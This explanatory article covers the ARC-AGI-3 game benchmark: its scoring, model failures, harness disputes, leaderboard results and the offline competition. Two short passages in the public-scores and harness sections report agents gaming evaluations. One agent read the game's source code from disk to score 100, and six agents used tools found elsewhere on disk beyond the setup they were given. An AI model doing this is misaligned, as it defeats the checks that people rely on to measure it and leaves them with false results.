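| 150 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 60 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 36 | 0.69 | 69% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20 | 2.25 | 115% (the maximum) |

Squaring the ratio makes waste expensive. Without the square, a system that needed twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit. The maximum stops a lucky exploit on one level from distorting the score for the whole game. (The equation in the foundation's paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent, but its text gives 115. *Schema* (2026), a paper about one of the systems described below, uses the version given here.)

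The game score gives later levels more weight. In a six-level game the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A system that matches the baseline on the first four levels and completes no more gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48 per cent. A system that finishes all six levels with twice the baseline number of actions gets 25 per cent. A score of 25 per cent can therefore come from finishing every game slowly or from solving a few games well and making little progress on the others.

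Beating the baseline on some levels can make up for slower play on others, but it can't raise a game's score above the weighted share of levels completed. A system can therefore score 100 per cent without matching the baseline on every level.

To limit costs, the foundation stops a system once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing the level after that point would earn 4 per cent at most. But a system that runs out of actions on level two also can't attempt the later levels, which count for more.

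### Why the first models failed

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, at 0.50 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had just reached 77.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, scored 0.40 per cent. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of the two models playing the public games. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and used AI coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it. A person then checked the findings.

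The most common failure was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key applying the paint. It never combined the two into a plan to rotate the container to the correct orientation and then dip it.

The models also mistook the games for ones they had seen in training. They interpreted unfamiliar mechanics as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many others, then wasted actions on moves that make sense only in those games. GPT-5.5, for example, treated ls20 as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at bricks. People draw such comparisons too, but the players whom Liu, Warrier and colleagues recorded could drop an idea when it didn't fit the game.

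Finally, a model could win a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the false hypothesis that a click teleported the active character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and the false hypothesis stopped it from making progress. A grid solver can also produce the correct output with an unintended rule, but in a game the next level may expose the mistake.

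The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among many others without committing to it. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is less direct. The model did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the foundation used a separate run that prompted it to describe its thinking more fully.

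### The dispute over the harness

A model needs a harness, software that sends it each grid and passes its chosen action back to the game. The foundation kept its own harness simple. It told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and that its reply would carry over to the next turn. The model had no tools and could keep notes only in its reply.

Before launch, the foundation had hired researchers to build more elaborate harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game tr87, but it stayed at 0.0 on bp35. The foundation concluded that a harness designed around known games doesn't help reliably with unknown ones, and that future AGI systems should not need one. It also released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human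 moves.

By July the standard scores had started to rise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones. ARC Prize reported on 24 July that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent and had finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the harness was holding its model back. OpenAI's models think in private messages before they reply, but the foundation's harness deleted those messages after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

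The harness also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once the text passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows about 42 grids. People take around 50 actions on one level of the game vc33, so a model could no longer have the start of a level in its conversation by the time it finished.

OpenAI turned on retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning messages in the conversation, and compaction, which summarises a conversation that grows too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

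The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2, but the scores come from different games. OpenAI used the public set, while the foundation's leaderboard uses the harder semi-private set. Chollet told the site that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but he considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

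### GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's suggestion on hidden games when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra. It ran the model on the semi-private set with the standard harness and with a "provider adapter", which retains private reasoning and compacts long conversations. The results varied with the model's reasoning effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
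|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The score depended heavily on reasoning effort with the standard harness but barely changed with the adapter, where even the setting with no extra reasoning scored 96.7 per cent. This fits OpenAI's explanation. A model that forgets its reasoning has to repeat it at every turn, so its score depends on how well it can do that within a single turn. The model also used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter on the runs that succeeded under both conditions.

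The maximum-effort run with the adapter beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used, on average, 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level. Before launch, the foundation had expected models to solve games but remain less efficient than people because they would explore more. It now describes a more binary pattern, in which a leading model that has understood a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as people.

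The model kept track of the game s5i5 in its notes, using a shorthand for the length of each coloured mechanism and the order in which to extend or shorten them. It also noted what each control on the grid did. In a separate test that let it run code, the model wrote a small set of programs for the game tu93. It began with a maze solver, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with the real grid.

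The score does not include cost. The cheapest run in the table cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. The foundation paid human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

The foundation now publishes scores for both harnesses because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions and lets each one decide what to write down. The provider adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. The December scores in the next table are from Faisal.

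| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

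Claude Fable 5.2 leads under identical conditions, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall.

### Harnesses that write the rules as a program

Outside developers had done much more than retain a model's reasoning. In July 2026 Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a language model write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against the moves so far, and use it to plan.

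For example, in an invented game, the first three presses of the right-hand key each move a blue square one cell to the right, so the model writes a program with that rule. On the fourth press, a grey cell is in the way and the square doesn't move. The program's prediction was wrong, so the model adds a rule that grey cells block movement and checks that the new program reproduces the results of all four presses. It can then search thousands of routes inside the program without taking any actions in the game. If the shortest route takes 12 presses, following it takes only 12 actions in the game.

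Zeng and colleagues report 98.98 per cent on the public games with Anthropic's models and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Whenever a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which can only raise the average.

*VISTA* (2026) presents a harness that sends the model pictures of the grid instead of having it write a program. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) reports that this harness scored 100 on the public games with Claude Opus 5.

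A program is also limited to the rules the model has noticed. Wu's own system, Kepler, uses the same approach as Schema and got stuck on the last level of the game sp80. The model's program reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 recorded moves but lacked a rule about how falling objects were deflected. The model reported searching about 410 million possible solutions without finding one that worked. It found the rule after Wu gave it the animation frames as images, though it also had its earlier notes, so the images may not have been essential. The search failed as many grid solvers had, because the solution needed an operation that the program didn't contain.

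### First play and replay

Kepler scored 100.00 on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 5 and 95.97 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Wu warns against comparing these scores with human ones, because the human baseline includes the actions people took to find out how a game worked, while Kepler's scores count only a final run. Before that run, the model learns the game and writes down a sequence of actions that solves it. A script then plays the sequence from the start without consulting the model.

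Kepler's scored levels with Opus 5 took 7,292 actions, but the logs contain at least 13,688, so at least 46% of the recorded actions did not count towards the score. On 181 of the 183 levels, the final run took no more actions than the human baseline. The model had therefore found efficient solutions, but it may not have learned the games as quickly as people do. According to Wu, several other systems with public scores near 100 also replay their solutions.

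The foundation's own tests count exploration, and its limit of five times the baseline applies while the model is still learning. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games are therefore much stronger evidence of fast learning than any replayed scores on public games.

Public scores have other problems. In one of Wu's runs, the agent found the game's source code on disk, read all 2,172 lines and scored 100 without modelling the game. A clean rerun scored 46.91. *Schema* points out that academic researchers can't use the hidden games, so most such systems have been tested only on the public set that their developers worked with.

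### The offline competition

In the games track of the Kaggle competition, each entry has one graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory and nine hours for the whole hidden set. Even if that set contained only the 55 private games, there would be less than ten minutes for each.

Early scores were very low. Tufa Labs won the first progress prize, which closed on 30 June, with a small open model that played by writing and running Python. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) gives its hidden score as 1.21. Banwait's own entry later reached 16.53. In the final results on 4 December, Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. The $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

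Banwait argues that the models' main difficulty is seeing the grid. In one test, when Gemini 3.1 Pro received the grid as 4,096 numbers, it spent 200 to 300 actions on the first level of ls20 without solving it. It solved the level in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in 6 when it could also use a description of the layout and write code. People take about 10. The test was a single trial on one level. The foundation argues from Opus 4.6's success on tr87 that neither perception nor the text format is the limiting factor, but that success shows only that the right strategy can overcome the format in some games.

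Frieder used the same base model as Banwait, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Each agent tests its ideas with short batches of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which remain available after the conversation becomes too long for the model. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, although one selected submission switched after six hours to weights improved beforehand with reinforcement learning. Frieder scored 59 points more than Banwait, which shows how much the score can depend on the harness and further training.

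### Does the ability belong to the model or the harness?

A score reflects both the model and the harness, but some harnesses add much more than others. The provider adapter only keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which contains nothing about a game beyond what the model has already worked out. When GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 per cent with this adapter, the ability to discover the rules and the goal therefore comes from the model. The people in the testing centre could also remember one move when they made the next, without having to write everything down.

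The standard harness also tests whether a model can leave itself good enough notes. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is a reasonable requirement, but failing it is weak evidence about whether a model can learn a new game. The adapter has a disadvantage too, because the foundation can't read the private reasoning it preserves, so testers have less evidence about how a model solved a game.

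When a harness includes strategies for ARC games, a high score is harder to credit to the model, because the harness's developers have studied the public games and done some of the thinking. Chollet distinguished a system's generalisation from its developers' to catch cases like this. Opus 4.6's scores of 97.1 and 0.0 with the Duke harness show how uneven the benefit can be.

Coding harnesses such as Kepler lie in between. The model writes the program, but people designed the routine of predicting, checking and planning. To measure how much this routine contributed, Wu gave six agents only basic tools, but all six found Kepler's tools elsewhere on the disk and used them. This made the comparison worthless, and Wu says the harness's contribution remains unmeasured.

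Wu also cites a simpler entry, which gave Anthropic's standard coding tool, Claude Code, an 11-line prompt and scored 96.2 on the public games. With the same prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7, compared with 95.97 in Kepler. The elaborate harness seems to have helped GPT-5.6 Sol a good deal but Anthropic's model little. ARC Prize reports that some small models in the offline competition also did better without additions. Tufa Labs' model played worse with hand-made tools, and the third-placed entry scored best with its extra components switched off.

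The foundation predicted at launch that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. The rise in standard scores from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in about nine months is consistent with that prediction, though better general reasoning or practice on similar games could also explain it.

### What comes after ARC-AGI-3

According to the foundation's paper, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human action efficiency on games it has never seen, averaged across all the private games. GPT-6 Astra came within a fraction of a point of a perfect score on the semi-private half with the adapter, and GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score. No offline system has achieved one on the fully private half.

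The foundation describes GPT-6 Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not regard the result as proof of AGI, and had said at launch that it would not. It also points out that the games have a narrow format. Their mechanics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal that its designer chose. Real situations are often more complicated and may have no defined end.

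According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. The foundation is also considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities.
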